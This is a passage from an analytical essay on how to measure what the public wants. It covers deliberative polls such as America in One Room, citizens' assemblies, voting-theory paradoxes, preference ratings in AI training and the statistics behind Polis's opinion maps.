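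A better defence is that organisers can share control of the context and test its influence. They can have opposing sides approve the same briefing, publish all the materials and let participants call their own witnesses. They can also write two briefings that both sides accept as fair, and randomly assign half the participants to each. If the two groups reach similar conclusions, the choice of briefing probably mattered little.

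Such a test needs more people than most mini-publics have. If opinion is evenly divided and 500 participants are split into two groups of 250, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/250 + 0.25/250), or about 9 percentage points. The test would usually miss steering that moved opinion by five points. The true margin would be wider, because people who discuss an issue in the same small group influence each other, so their opinions are not independent.

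It is also hard to say which influences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that avoiding manipulation requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing someone's values, and that there is no obvious way to do this. *Constructive Alignment* argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects those preferences and one that makes them easier to satisfy can score equally well. An assembly has the same problem if its organisers judge it by how satisfied the participants are at the end.

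Organisers therefore cannot guarantee that the context they supply won't steer people, but they can make steering more difficult and help outsiders detect it. That is enough to justify briefing people about an unfamiliar policy, provided the organisers have no stake in the result or share control with those who want a different result.

### What exchanging reasons adds

A person with a good briefing can deliberate alone. Konya and colleagues treat individual and collective deliberation as two ends of a scale. Where a process falls on it depends on how many people take part, how they interact and how they relate to the decision. Their definition of humanity's will includes every individual's preferences, because they think it ethically dubious to begin by leaving some of them out, and it requires no discussion.

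Voters deciding about a reactor should know the needs of the people the decision affects, including nearby residents, workers who would lose their jobs and everyone who pays an electricity bill. A private choice, such as which phone to buy, doesn't require considering other people's reasons. A good briefing can cover much of what voters should know, but discussion can also produce new options. Residents who fear an accident and workers who fear unemployment might agree to finish the plant on condition that an independent inspector can shut it down. A questionnaire that offered only "finish" and "abandon" would not have found that compromise, however the answers were counted.

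A platform where people add statements for others to vote on can also find such an option, if someone thinks of it. It is worse at developing one, because people can't learn what to change from votes against their statements. But discussion becomes harder as the group grows. Konya and colleagues point out that even with a few hundred participants, it would take too long for everyone to learn and respond to everyone else's perspective. How much people need to exchange reasons for us to measure what they want is therefore a matter of degree. Written reasons can partly replace discussion, but how far is an empirical question.

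The deliberative democrats' claim about legitimacy is a separate matter, because a survey could perfectly predict the outcome of a discussion without anyone giving or hearing a reason. A survey signal will therefore be insufficient for anyone who accepts their claim, however much context the respondents received, but not for someone who thinks a fair vote is justification enough.

The condition about effects on the future is a problem for deliberation as well as for polls. If an answer reveals what people want only when they know what it will do, an assembly whose report nobody has promised to read has the same defect as a phone survey whose results may never be used. Revel and Pénigaud report a similar objection, that talk without a decision isn't deliberation, because deliberating means weighing a course of action. The Korean panel met the condition better because the president had promised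 to respect its recommendation. The result doesn't have to bind the government, though. A promise to answer each recommendation in public would also give participants' answers an effect they understood, if a smaller one.

### Whether there is a collective will to find

Talk of a signal implies that something was there before anyone measured it. Revel and Pénigaud deny this in the case of a collective will. They hold that it is indeterminate, meaning that no fact about what the people want exists independently of the procedure for finding out. Part of their case rests on voting theory. Suppose that seven voters rank three options:

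| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If the option with the most first choices wins, *a* wins with four. The Borda count, another common rule, gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Option *a* gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, *b* gets (4 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 9, and *c* gets (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4, so *b* wins. The winner depends on the rule, even though nobody has changed their mind or lacks information. A majority puts *a* first, but nobody puts *b* last, and the voters' preferences alone do not settle which fact should count for more.

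The example also shows a drawback of telling people exactly how their answers will be used. If two of the four voters who favour *a* pretend to like *b* least, *b* loses two points and *a* wins 8 to 7. A respondent who thinks her answer has no consequences may answer carelessly, but she has no reason to misstate her ranking. If she knows how a system will use her ranking, she may answer more carefully but less honestly.

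Deliberation does not remove the problem. Participants might converge on one option, which every sensible rule would then choose, but they might just as well understand each other perfectly and still keep the rankings in the table. Revel and Pénigaud add that the setting affects the preferences themselves. People may vote differently in public, where they are answerable to others, than in secret, where they are protected from coercion. Neither kind of ballot reveals the real will of the group.

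Their greatest fear is that someone will claim to know precisely what the people want. A ruler who could say that a machine had established this could treat any opponent as defying a will that the opponent supposedly shares. They think the results of polls, platforms and language models should guide the public's decisions without determining them.

Some procedures for finding out what people want are better than others. Revel and Pénigaud describe "reasonable representations" of the public, which respond to real changes in what people think and can be wrong, and suggest two criteria for them. The mirror criterion requires that citizens be able to recognise themselves in the result. The reflective criterion requires that they have thought about what they want in light of other, conflicting values. An ordinary poll is meant to meet only the mirror criterion. A deliberative poll is meant to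 meet both, though it still limits people to options someone else has chosen.

Given this objection, supporters of context can no longer claim that deliberation uncovers what people wanted all along, but they can still argue that a view formed with relevant facts and reasons is a better basis for a decision than one formed without them. The objection is a bigger problem for the will matrix, because every use Konya and colleagues propose for it depends on a rule for combining people's views, and they have not chosen one. They could publish the results under several rules. Decision-makers could then have some confidence in any result that was the same under all of them, and where the results differed, they could see that choosing a rule was a political decision.

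### Correcting what people want

A voter who says she wants nuclear reactors closed may reasonably feel insulted when an official tells her she would change her mind if she understood the science. An official who gives her the science and asks again is less open to the charge of paternalism than one who works out what she would say and acts on that, because she can still reject the science and repeat her answer.

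The best-known proposal of this second sort is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which set out an objective for a future AI that would be friendly to humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge. These predicted wants are *idealised preferences*, which people would have under better conditions than they have ever experienced.

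LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives an example that makes the idea attractive. Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond he wants. He asks for box A, but a friend knows the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but would not get him the diamond. As in the reactor example, his instrumental want rests on a false belief. Konya and colleagues therefore read Yudkowsky's extrapolation as error correction, which turns a will matrix with misinformed parts into one without them.

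This reading fits "knew more" better than the rest of the formula. Fred is missing only one fact, and his goal stays the same, but becoming more the person one wishes to be may change the goal. People also disagree about what would make them wiser. One might recommend a course in statistics and another a year in a monastery, and an AI would have to choose between them or justify not choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such an ideal into practice. They consider aiming at informed preferences a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they learn something. It gives no guidance when people's values change through experience, by choice or by gradual drift, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

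Even in the simple case, Fred can open the box, a safeguard that humanity would lack. If an AI reports that people would approve of a policy after ideal reflection, it can always attribute their objections to a lack of reflection. A mini-public supports a much weaker claim, about what ordinary people conclude after a few days, but its members can contradict the organisers in their own words, and other researchers can repeat the exercise with a different sample.

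Taking every stated want at face value also carries some risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A woman who has never had the chance of an education may say that she doesn't want one. Showing her what other women have done before asking what she wants interferes with her preference, but it takes her seriously in a way that enrolling her without asking does not.

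### Present opinion and consent

A simpler objection to relying on considered judgements is that most people do not hold them. Suppose that 60 percent of a mini-public supports a licence for large AI models, while a poll in the same week finds 35 percent support in the country. Most of the people who will pay for the scheme, obey it and vote at the next election took no part in the mini-public. They have not consented to the scheme just because a sample of their fellow citizens came to support it. The mirror criterion applies here too, since Revel and Pénigaud hold that people must feel seen before they can consent to power.

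A government should then treat the two figures as answers to different questions and not average them. The mini-public's 60 percent is evidence that ordinary people can come to support the policy when they study it. But with only 35 percent support in the poll, the government has evidence that it has not yet made its case, and that passing the law now would probably provoke resentment.

The poll is also a check on the organisers. When a mini-public's views end up far from those of the rest of the country, someone should be able to say which facts or arguments explain the difference. The result deserves some weight if those arguments also persuade people who hear them outside the event, but if they persuade only the participants, there is reason to suspect the briefing or group pressure.

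### Preference ratings in AI training

AI developers already use a survey signal to decide how their systems behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from a language model and mark the ones they think are better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Konya and colleagues count this as a narrow way of finding out what people want, because raters judge an answer and not what will happen if people act on it. A rater may prefer confident medical advice without knowing that it would harm the patient. They propose asking people which outcomes they want and having a model predict which answers would lead to those outcomes. This is an improvement only if the model predicts consequences better than the raters do.

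Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers also misdescribe what the ratings measure. Raters usually answer a specific question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. They are judging how good something is of its kind, which reveals little about what they want overall. A reward model trained on these ratings may be a fair guide in similar situations but a poor one elsewhere. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but the developer didn't ask whether they think such a model should exist once they consider the law and the writers, so their answers aren't evidence that they do.

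Combining the ratings also involves a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training one reward model on many people's comparisons amounts to using the Borda count. With the seven voters above, this method would favour *b* over the majority's first choice, and a developer could adopt it without considering that rule. Equal weighting can also hurt minorities. If most raters don't notice a form of abuse aimed at a small group, the model will not learn to avoid it. Possible remedies include recruiting more raters from that group or giving some of its members a veto. Better briefing would help raters recognise the abuse, but someone would still have to decide how much their objections should count.

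Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence about people's values and should not be the target of training. They propose that developers train a system to meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. Where negotiation fails, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This makes the proposal easier to apply, but it has the same problem as extrapolated volition, because someone has to predict the agreement and the parties cannot reject it. Actual negotiation avoids this problem but requires somewhere for the parties to meet and a body with the authority to act on what they decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that better algorithms will not provide either.

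## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Fishkin first described the deliberative poll in 1988. Much of the statistical evidence about mini-publics comes from this format, because its organisers survey participants before and after the event.

### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The organisers write a briefing document that lists specific proposals with the main arguments for and against each. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the document for accuracy and balance. A polling organisation then questions a random sample of the population. The respondents have not yet seen the materials, so this first survey is an ordinary opinion poll.

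The organisers then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and assign people at random to groups of about a dozen. A moderator, trained not to reveal any views, takes each group through the arguments in the briefing and asks for other arguments. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer in front of all the participants. Nobody takes a vote or asks for a show of hands. Before going home, each participant answers the original questionnaire again in confidence.

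The news can change opinions between the two surveys, so where possible the organisers also survey a control group, whose members answer both questionnaires but receive no briefing and do not attend. Suppose that support for a proposal rises from 40 to 55 percent among the participants and from 41 to 45 percent in the control group. The estimated effect of the event is then 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, but not the effect of differences between the people who attend and the people who only fill in questionnaires.

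### How a citizens' assembly differs

Organisers usually choose the members of a citizens' assembly through two lotteries. They invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw between 50 and 200 members from those who accept, with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members meet for longer than the participants in a deliberative poll, often over several weekends, and vote on the recommendations they write. In 2004 an assembly of about 160 people in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system for the province. The government put the proposal to a referendum, where it fell short of the 60 percent of the vote it needed.

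Fishkin and his co-authors prefer confidential questionnaires because people trying to agree on a recommendation may feel pressure to conform. An assembly can reduce this pressure by voting in secret, but its members still have to negotiate the recommendation's text. The advantage of an assembly is that members can write their own proposals instead of only rating the ones on a questionnaire.

An assembly's small size also makes it a less precise measure of public opinion. By the usual formula, the margin of error for an evenly divided public is about 10 percentage points with 100 people and about 4 with 500. So if 56 of 100 members vote for a recommendation, the vote is weak evidence that most of the public would have done the same, even if the lottery worked perfectly.

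### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 from its standing panel of survey respondents. All but three participants stayed to the end. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. These discussions alternated with expert panels, and each session lasted 90 minutes.

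Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised. On each of the 26, before deliberating, at least 15 percent of Democrats chose one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans chose the other, and most members of each party who took a side were on the same side as the group at their party's end. The table gives the average ratings for five of the 26.

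| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
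| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |

Some of these shifts were very large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for the bonds, a centrepiece of one Democratic presidential candidate's campaign, fell from 62 to 21 percent. The control group's views hardly changed.

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant. One of the 19 is the change on the trade agreement, where Republicans crossed over to the Democrats' side but the gap did not shrink significantly. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in renewable energy, the gap widened slightly.

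Over the weekend, the average gap between the parties across all 26 proposals fell by roughly a quarter, from about 3.9 points to about 3.0. It usually shrank without the parties meeting in the middle. On every proposal in the table, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap shrank because one moved further.

Fishkin and colleagues also examined the people who had started at 0 or 10. On all 26 proposals, the Democrats and Republicans at opposite extremes moved closer together. This alone does not show that they changed their minds. Someone who answered 10 cannot go higher, so if answers vary a little at random, as they do in ordinary surveys, the average of those who started at 10 will fall even if nobody's opinion has changed. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, because random variation should affect that group in the same way. The participants' movement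 was still significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers allowed for the control group's movement.

Participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a "feeling thermometer", where a higher number means a warmer feeling, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group stayed at about 20. The increases are large compared with those in similar experiments. Both parties still rated each other far below their own side, which Democrats rated at 74 and Republicans at 66.

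### Whether the effects lasted

The researchers surveyed both groups again ten months later, in July 2020, during a bitter presidential campaign. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average had dropped from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but by July it was back to 4.01. On the economy, it had risen from 4.26 to 4.79 over the weekend, but by July it had fallen to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the participants kept little or none of the change in their policy views. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded considerably.

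Fishkin and colleagues reply that the reversal does not matter if the purpose is to consult the public. They argue that a government wants to know what people think when they have just studied an issue, and that nobody rejects a jury's verdict because the jurors have since forgotten the evidence. This is a sound defence of consultation, but a government that acts on the results will face voters who have gone back to their usual sources of news or who never attended. It is also unclear why people changed back. They may have forgotten the arguments or heard good new ones.

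Surprisingly, just before the election, 59.5 percent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points, compared with a Biden lead of 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth listening to. In July they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, something the organisers had not taught them.

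Much of the gap in voting may have another cause, because the participants differed from the control group before they arrived in Dallas. They were better educated, less likely to be white or own a home, and slightly less likely to be Republicans. They were also already 0.33 points more liberal on the policy score, which is more than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved them. Participants had to give up a long weekend, while the control group only had to answer questionnaires, and that alone would attract somewhat different people.

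The researchers knew about this problem and showed that dropout from later surveys did not explain the gap, since the differences between the groups stayed about the same throughout. They also built a statistical model that used control group members' characteristics and opinions in 2019 to predict their votes, then applied it to the participants. It predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those with scores between 3 and 5, just to the left of centre. This result is better evidence than the 28-point lead, though the model could not adjust for traits the researchers had not measured.

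A further analysis estimated that the change in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and about 5 in the group just left of centre. The raw difference in Biden's support was 15 points, so the change in views explains only a small part of it. The weekend probably made some people more engaged with politics, but its effect on how they voted is much less certain. Fishkin and Bolotnyy have since reported on a larger experiment with automated moderators and another one-year follow-up in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*.

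### Information or discussion

The participants in Dallas read a briefing, listened to experts and talked to strangers for hours, and any of these could have changed their minds. It would be useful to know which, because sending a briefing to 10,000 people costs little more than an ordinary survey, while putting them into moderated groups of 13 would require almost 800 groups.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury, a mini-public of one or two dozen people, on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that "deliberation within", a person's private weighing of the evidence, may matter far more than deliberative democrats usually assume.

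The jury is only a small piece of evidence, and the jurors received the information before the discussion, which favoured the information in the comparison. Anyone the information alone could persuade had already changed their mind by the time the discussion began. The jurors also knew they would be discussing the issue, which may have made them listen more carefully. The psychologist Ziva Kunda found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgements.

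Fishkin and colleagues take the opposite view. They cite two experiments in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In one, a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar and her co-authors had half the groups discuss the future of the local airport first and the other half discuss sharing tax revenue between towns first. They surveyed everyone before the groups swapped subjects. Everyone had received the same briefing, so any difference between the halves came from what happened at the event. Deliberating changed views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, much more than views about the airport, a long-running local dispute.

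These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "information" meant a document that people could skim or ignore in New Haven and a programme of evidence that the jurors attended together in Australia. One would expect both results if people learn most from experts they can question and little from a leaflet they have no reason to read. To separate the effects of information and discussion properly, researchers would need to give everyone the same briefing and expert sessions, then choose at random who also joins a discussion group.

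Fishkin and colleagues also warn that information alone can make partisans more certain of what they already believed. This argument has since weakened, because Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on dozens of political claims and rarely found that people moved away from the facts.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people information about an issue but does not have them discuss it. It briefs a large online sample on a proposal before Congress, asks how convincing they find each of several arguments for and against it, and then asks what they would recommend. Experts on different sides review the text beforehand. Respondents have to consider opposing arguments, which an ordinary poll does not require, and the process takes minutes instead of the days a deliberative poll takes. In 2020 the Program listed nearly 150 policies that majorities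 of both Republicans and Democrats supported.

Respondents from both parties might have supported many of those policies without the briefing, so their agreement afterward does not prove that the briefing produced it. To test whether it did, the Program would have to ask a random half of the sample the same final question without the briefing. Respondents to a briefed survey also have nobody to ask when they raise an objection that the briefing did not anticipate, or wonder how a rule would affect their own town.

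Niemeyer has since put more weight on group discussion. In *How Deliberation Happens*, he endorses the view that humans reason poorly alone but not in groups, and he and his co-authors offer a new way to measure how far citizens reason together. For the moment, briefing people and then surveying them looks like good value when a policy is unfamiliar and the arguments about it are well known. The cost of discussion is easier to justify when people need to learn how a policy affects others, or when nobody has yet written down all the objections.

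### Group polarisation

Group discussion could also make people's judgement worse. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that members of a group tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards, which he calls the law of group polarisation. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* illustrates this with a jury deciding how much a company should pay in punitive damages after injuring a child. Before the discussion, the median juror favours $1 million. In experiments with mock juries, Sunstein and his colleagues found that groups usually settled on a higher award than their median member had wanted.

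Sunstein gives two explanations. In a group where most people lean the same way, most of the arguments members raise support that side, so each member hears new reasons for what she already thought. People also compare themselves with the others and adjust their position to keep their standing in the group.

A deliberative poll should weaken both mechanisms. The moderator raises the arguments on each side even if nobody in the group holds them, and members give their final views in a confidential questionnaire, so they never have to reveal them to the group. Random assignment also makes lopsided groups less common, but some will still occur by chance. If the public is evenly divided, about one in eleven groups of 13 will have at least ten people on the same side. If the public is divided 80 to 20, nearly a quarter of the groups will have at most one person from the minority.

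In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested 21 deliberative polls for three kinds of harm. They counted each small group's views on each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601. A group homogenises if its members' views become less varied. It polarises if its average moves towards the nearer end of the scale, say from 6.5 to 7.5 out of 10. Domination means the average moves towards the views of the more socially advantaged members, such as men or the better educated.

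They found no strong or regular pattern of any of these. Members' views became very slightly more alike, and groups were slightly more likely to move towards the middle of the scale than towards the extreme. Researchers who randomised the seating at a series of American town-hall meetings also found patterns of persuasion that did not fit Sunstein's law.

These results show that Sunstein's law does not hold in mixed groups with a moderator and balanced materials. They do not refute Sunstein, whose main concern is with like-minded people talking among themselves. Because the results are averages, some groups could still have polarised badly if others moved the opposite way. Fishkin is a co-author, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in the method would be useful.

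Sunstein's definition of "polarisation" differs from the one Fishkin and colleagues used in Dallas. On a proposal to admit fewer refugees, Democrats moved from 3.30 to 2.39, further from the midpoint and towards the extreme they already favoured, which Sunstein would call polarisation. Fishkin and colleagues count the same proposal as depolarisation because Republicans moved even more in the same direction, which brought the parties closer together.

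### Voting cycles

Even a group of perfectly informed people may have no stable majority view. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered the problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose that a country is considering whether to expand nuclear power (A), keep it at its present level (B) or phase it out (C), and that its voters form three equal blocs:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
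|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders | A | B | C |
| Keepers | B | C | A |
| Closers | C | A | B |

The expanders and closers prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. The expanders and keepers prefer B to C, so B beats C. But the keepers and closers prefer C to A, so C beats A. This is a voting cycle, in which every option loses to another. A chairman who holds two votes in succession can choose the winner by choosing the order. When A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. When B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. The political scientist William Riker argued that cycles and similar paradoxes make it meaningless to speak of the will of the people.

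The closers' ranking is the unusual one because they most want to phase out nuclear power but would rather expand it than keep it as it is. Perhaps they think a small nuclear industry has all the fixed costs of a large one and few of the benefits. Suppose discussion leads them to see the question as simply how much nuclear power the country should have. They want as little as possible, so their ranking becomes C, then B, then A.

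All three rankings now fit on a single line from expansion to phase-out. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. B now beats A with the votes of the keepers and closers, and C with those of the expanders and keepers. The cycle has gone, although every bloc has the same first choice as before. The economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

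Deliberation can therefore produce a stable majority if it gets people to agree on what the dispute is about, even if they still disagree about what to do. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether deliberation produces this kind of agreement in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using rankings that participants in deliberative polls gave before and after deliberating. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. In the example, the share is two thirds before the discussion, because the closers put B last, and rises to 100% afterwards.

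List and his co-authors found that this share generally rose, with larger increases on issues to which the public had paid little attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so that kind of agreement does not explain the increase. Cycles become less likely as the share approaches 100 percent, so it can be useful without reaching that level.

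The value of this depends on how often cycles happen, and researchers who have looked for them in real elections and surveys have found few. There may also be a drawback. The closers had a coherent reason for ranking the status quo last, and they may have dropped it because it got no attention in the discussion. A briefing that lists the options from most to least nuclear power already encourages people to see them in that order. The increase in single-peaked preferences could therefore come from the organisers' layout as well as from participants understanding each other, and comparing rankings before and after can't separate the two effects.

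### Who accepts the invitation

Organisers choose whom to invite by lottery, but the people invited can decline. NORC (2020) reported a recruitment response rate of 34 percent for the panel from which it drew the participants in Dallas, which is high for an American survey. The organisers then had to find panel members willing to spend a long weekend talking about politics. Citizens' assemblies take more time, and their organisers first contact people by unsolicited letter. If organisers send 20,000 invitations and 1,000 people accept, 95 percent of those invited have excluded themselves before the second lottery.

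Quotas correct for some of this. If too few young men accept, the organisers can give those who do a better chance of a seat. But like the weights in a poll, quotas can't correct for differences within a group. Suppose half of all young men are worried about climate change, and they are three times as likely as the other half to accept an invitation to a climate assembly. Three quarters of the young men in the second lottery will be worried, so an assembly with the right number of young men will still have too many who are worried.

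Organisers can deal with this example by asking people about the subject when they reply and setting quotas based on their answers. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020 by asking how concerned people were about climate change. Paying members and covering their travel and childcare also helps bring in people who could not otherwise afford to attend. Neither measure does much about traits that are harder to ask about, such as confidence in speaking to strangers or willingness to be persuaded.

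Deliberative polls have a further defence in the first survey and the control group, which reveal many of the differences between participants and non-participants. The Dallas participants were better educated than the control group, but the two groups answered almost identically when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. They also did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. This makes it less likely that the Dallas event attracted only unusually open-minded people.

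Some defenders add that self-selection biases the level of support more than the change. A sample that starts five points too liberal may also end five points too liberal, in which case the measured shift is still right. That holds only if the people who stayed at home would have changed by the same amount. In the follow-up to America in One Room, people without a college degree departed most from the model's predictions of how they would vote, and the event had trouble attracting people with little education. The average effect on the whole public might therefore be larger than the effect on participants.

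### Who sets the agenda

Most safeguards against steering deal with what participants read and hear. In Dallas, a nonpartisan committee and experts with opposing views checked the briefing, and groups could send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers during the event. More than 90 percent of participants, and more than 90 percent of the Republicans among them, strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

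A sceptic could still point out that average opinion moved to the left on four of the five subjects, and especially far on immigration. Fishkin and colleagues note that many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and that their perspectives became part of the discussion. Such stories may have given Republicans information they had lacked, or they may have had more influence than equally relevant arguments about wages or border control that nobody illustrated with a personal story.

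Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberation can move people in either direction, and that on the economy it moved them to the right. This is good evidence against a general liberal bias in the event, but weaker evidence against bias on immigration, because a briefing or a panel could be balanced on one subject and tilted on another. Similar results from organisers with different politics would be more convincing than adding more committees.

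Letting participants change the list of proposals is harder in a deliberative poll than in a citizens' assembly, because the questionnaire has to be the same before and after deliberation. In Dallas, some participants turned against a $15 national minimum wage because it would be the same everywhere, despite differences between places. They could record this objection only by rating the proposal lower, so their answers looked the same as those of people who opposed any increase. A citizens' assembly could have recommended a minimum wage that varied with local prices.

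An assembly's members rarely choose their subject, however. British Columbia's legislature limited its assembly to considering the electoral system. The German-speaking region of Belgium has given citizens more control over the subject than most places have. Since 2019 it has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lottery for 18 months, who decide which questions go to separate assemblies of up to 50 people. The government there can no longer keep citizens from considering an awkward question by not asking it, but it can still reject their recommendations.

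## Mapping the opinions of large groups: Polis, Remesh and Community Notes

The citizens on Belgium's council choose the subject of a consultation. On Polis, Remesh and Community Notes, participants write the options they vote on, unlike in a fixed poll. Governments have used Polis to consult the public on new laws, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used it to gather rules for a language model. The United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) note in *The Structure of Bridging*. The social network X uses Community Notes to attach corrections to misleading posts.

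All three store votes in an opinion matrix, like the will matrix but far smaller. They also all use *bridging*, which means selecting statements that win support from groups that otherwise disagree.

### How Polis draws its map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), most of whom helped to build Polis, describe the software in their paper *Polis*. The organisers ask an open question and can add a few statements to start the discussion. Participants see other people's statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass on as many as they like. They can also write new statements, but they cannot reply to anyone, because Small and colleagues wanted to make it harder for individuals to take the conversation off topic. Moderators can remove abusive or irrelevant statements.

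The software picks the next statement partly at random, with a probability proportional to

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where N is the number of votes the statement already has and E is higher for statements that help to tell participants apart. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and 2 after 15 votes. After squaring, a new statement is therefore about 20 times as likely to appear as an otherwise identical one with 15 votes. The first factor favours statements people agree with, so an unpopular view reaches fewer people.

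In the matrix, an agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. The software drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement.

Each participant's votes are now a row of perhaps a hundred numbers. Principal component analysis reduces these to two. It finds the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining differences as possible. The two combinations become the axes of a map on which people who vote alike are close together. If people who call a taxi app safe also tend to call it convenient and to oppose banning it, all three statements will count towards the same axis.

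Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before. Small and colleagues admit this correction is somewhat ad hoc.

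The last step, k-means clustering, divides the map into opinion groups. The program starts with provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, accepts that there is no one right way to find opinion groups.

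### Representative and consensus statements

Polis describes each group by the statements that set it apart. It first estimates the probability that a member of the group will vote a certain way on a statement:

P = (1 + number who voted that way) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and stop it from reaching 0 or 1 after a few votes. The statement's representativeness is this estimate divided by the same estimate for everyone outside the group, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments*. If 38 of 48 voters in a group agree with a statement and 12 of 98 voters outside it do, the estimates are 39/50 = 0.78 and 13/100 = 0.13, so members are six times as likely to agree. When the software selects statements to display, it also considers how many votes the ratio is based on.

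To find consensus, Polis multiplies the groups' probabilities of agreeing with a statement. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 10 percent in another scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one with 60 percent in both scores 0.36. Group size doesn't affect the score, so opposition from a small group can give a low score to a statement that everyone else supports. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this as a deliberate protection against the tyranny of the majority. It also warns that the scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. They depend on the number of groups too, since a statement with 80 percent support everywhere scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

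### What bridging rewards and hides

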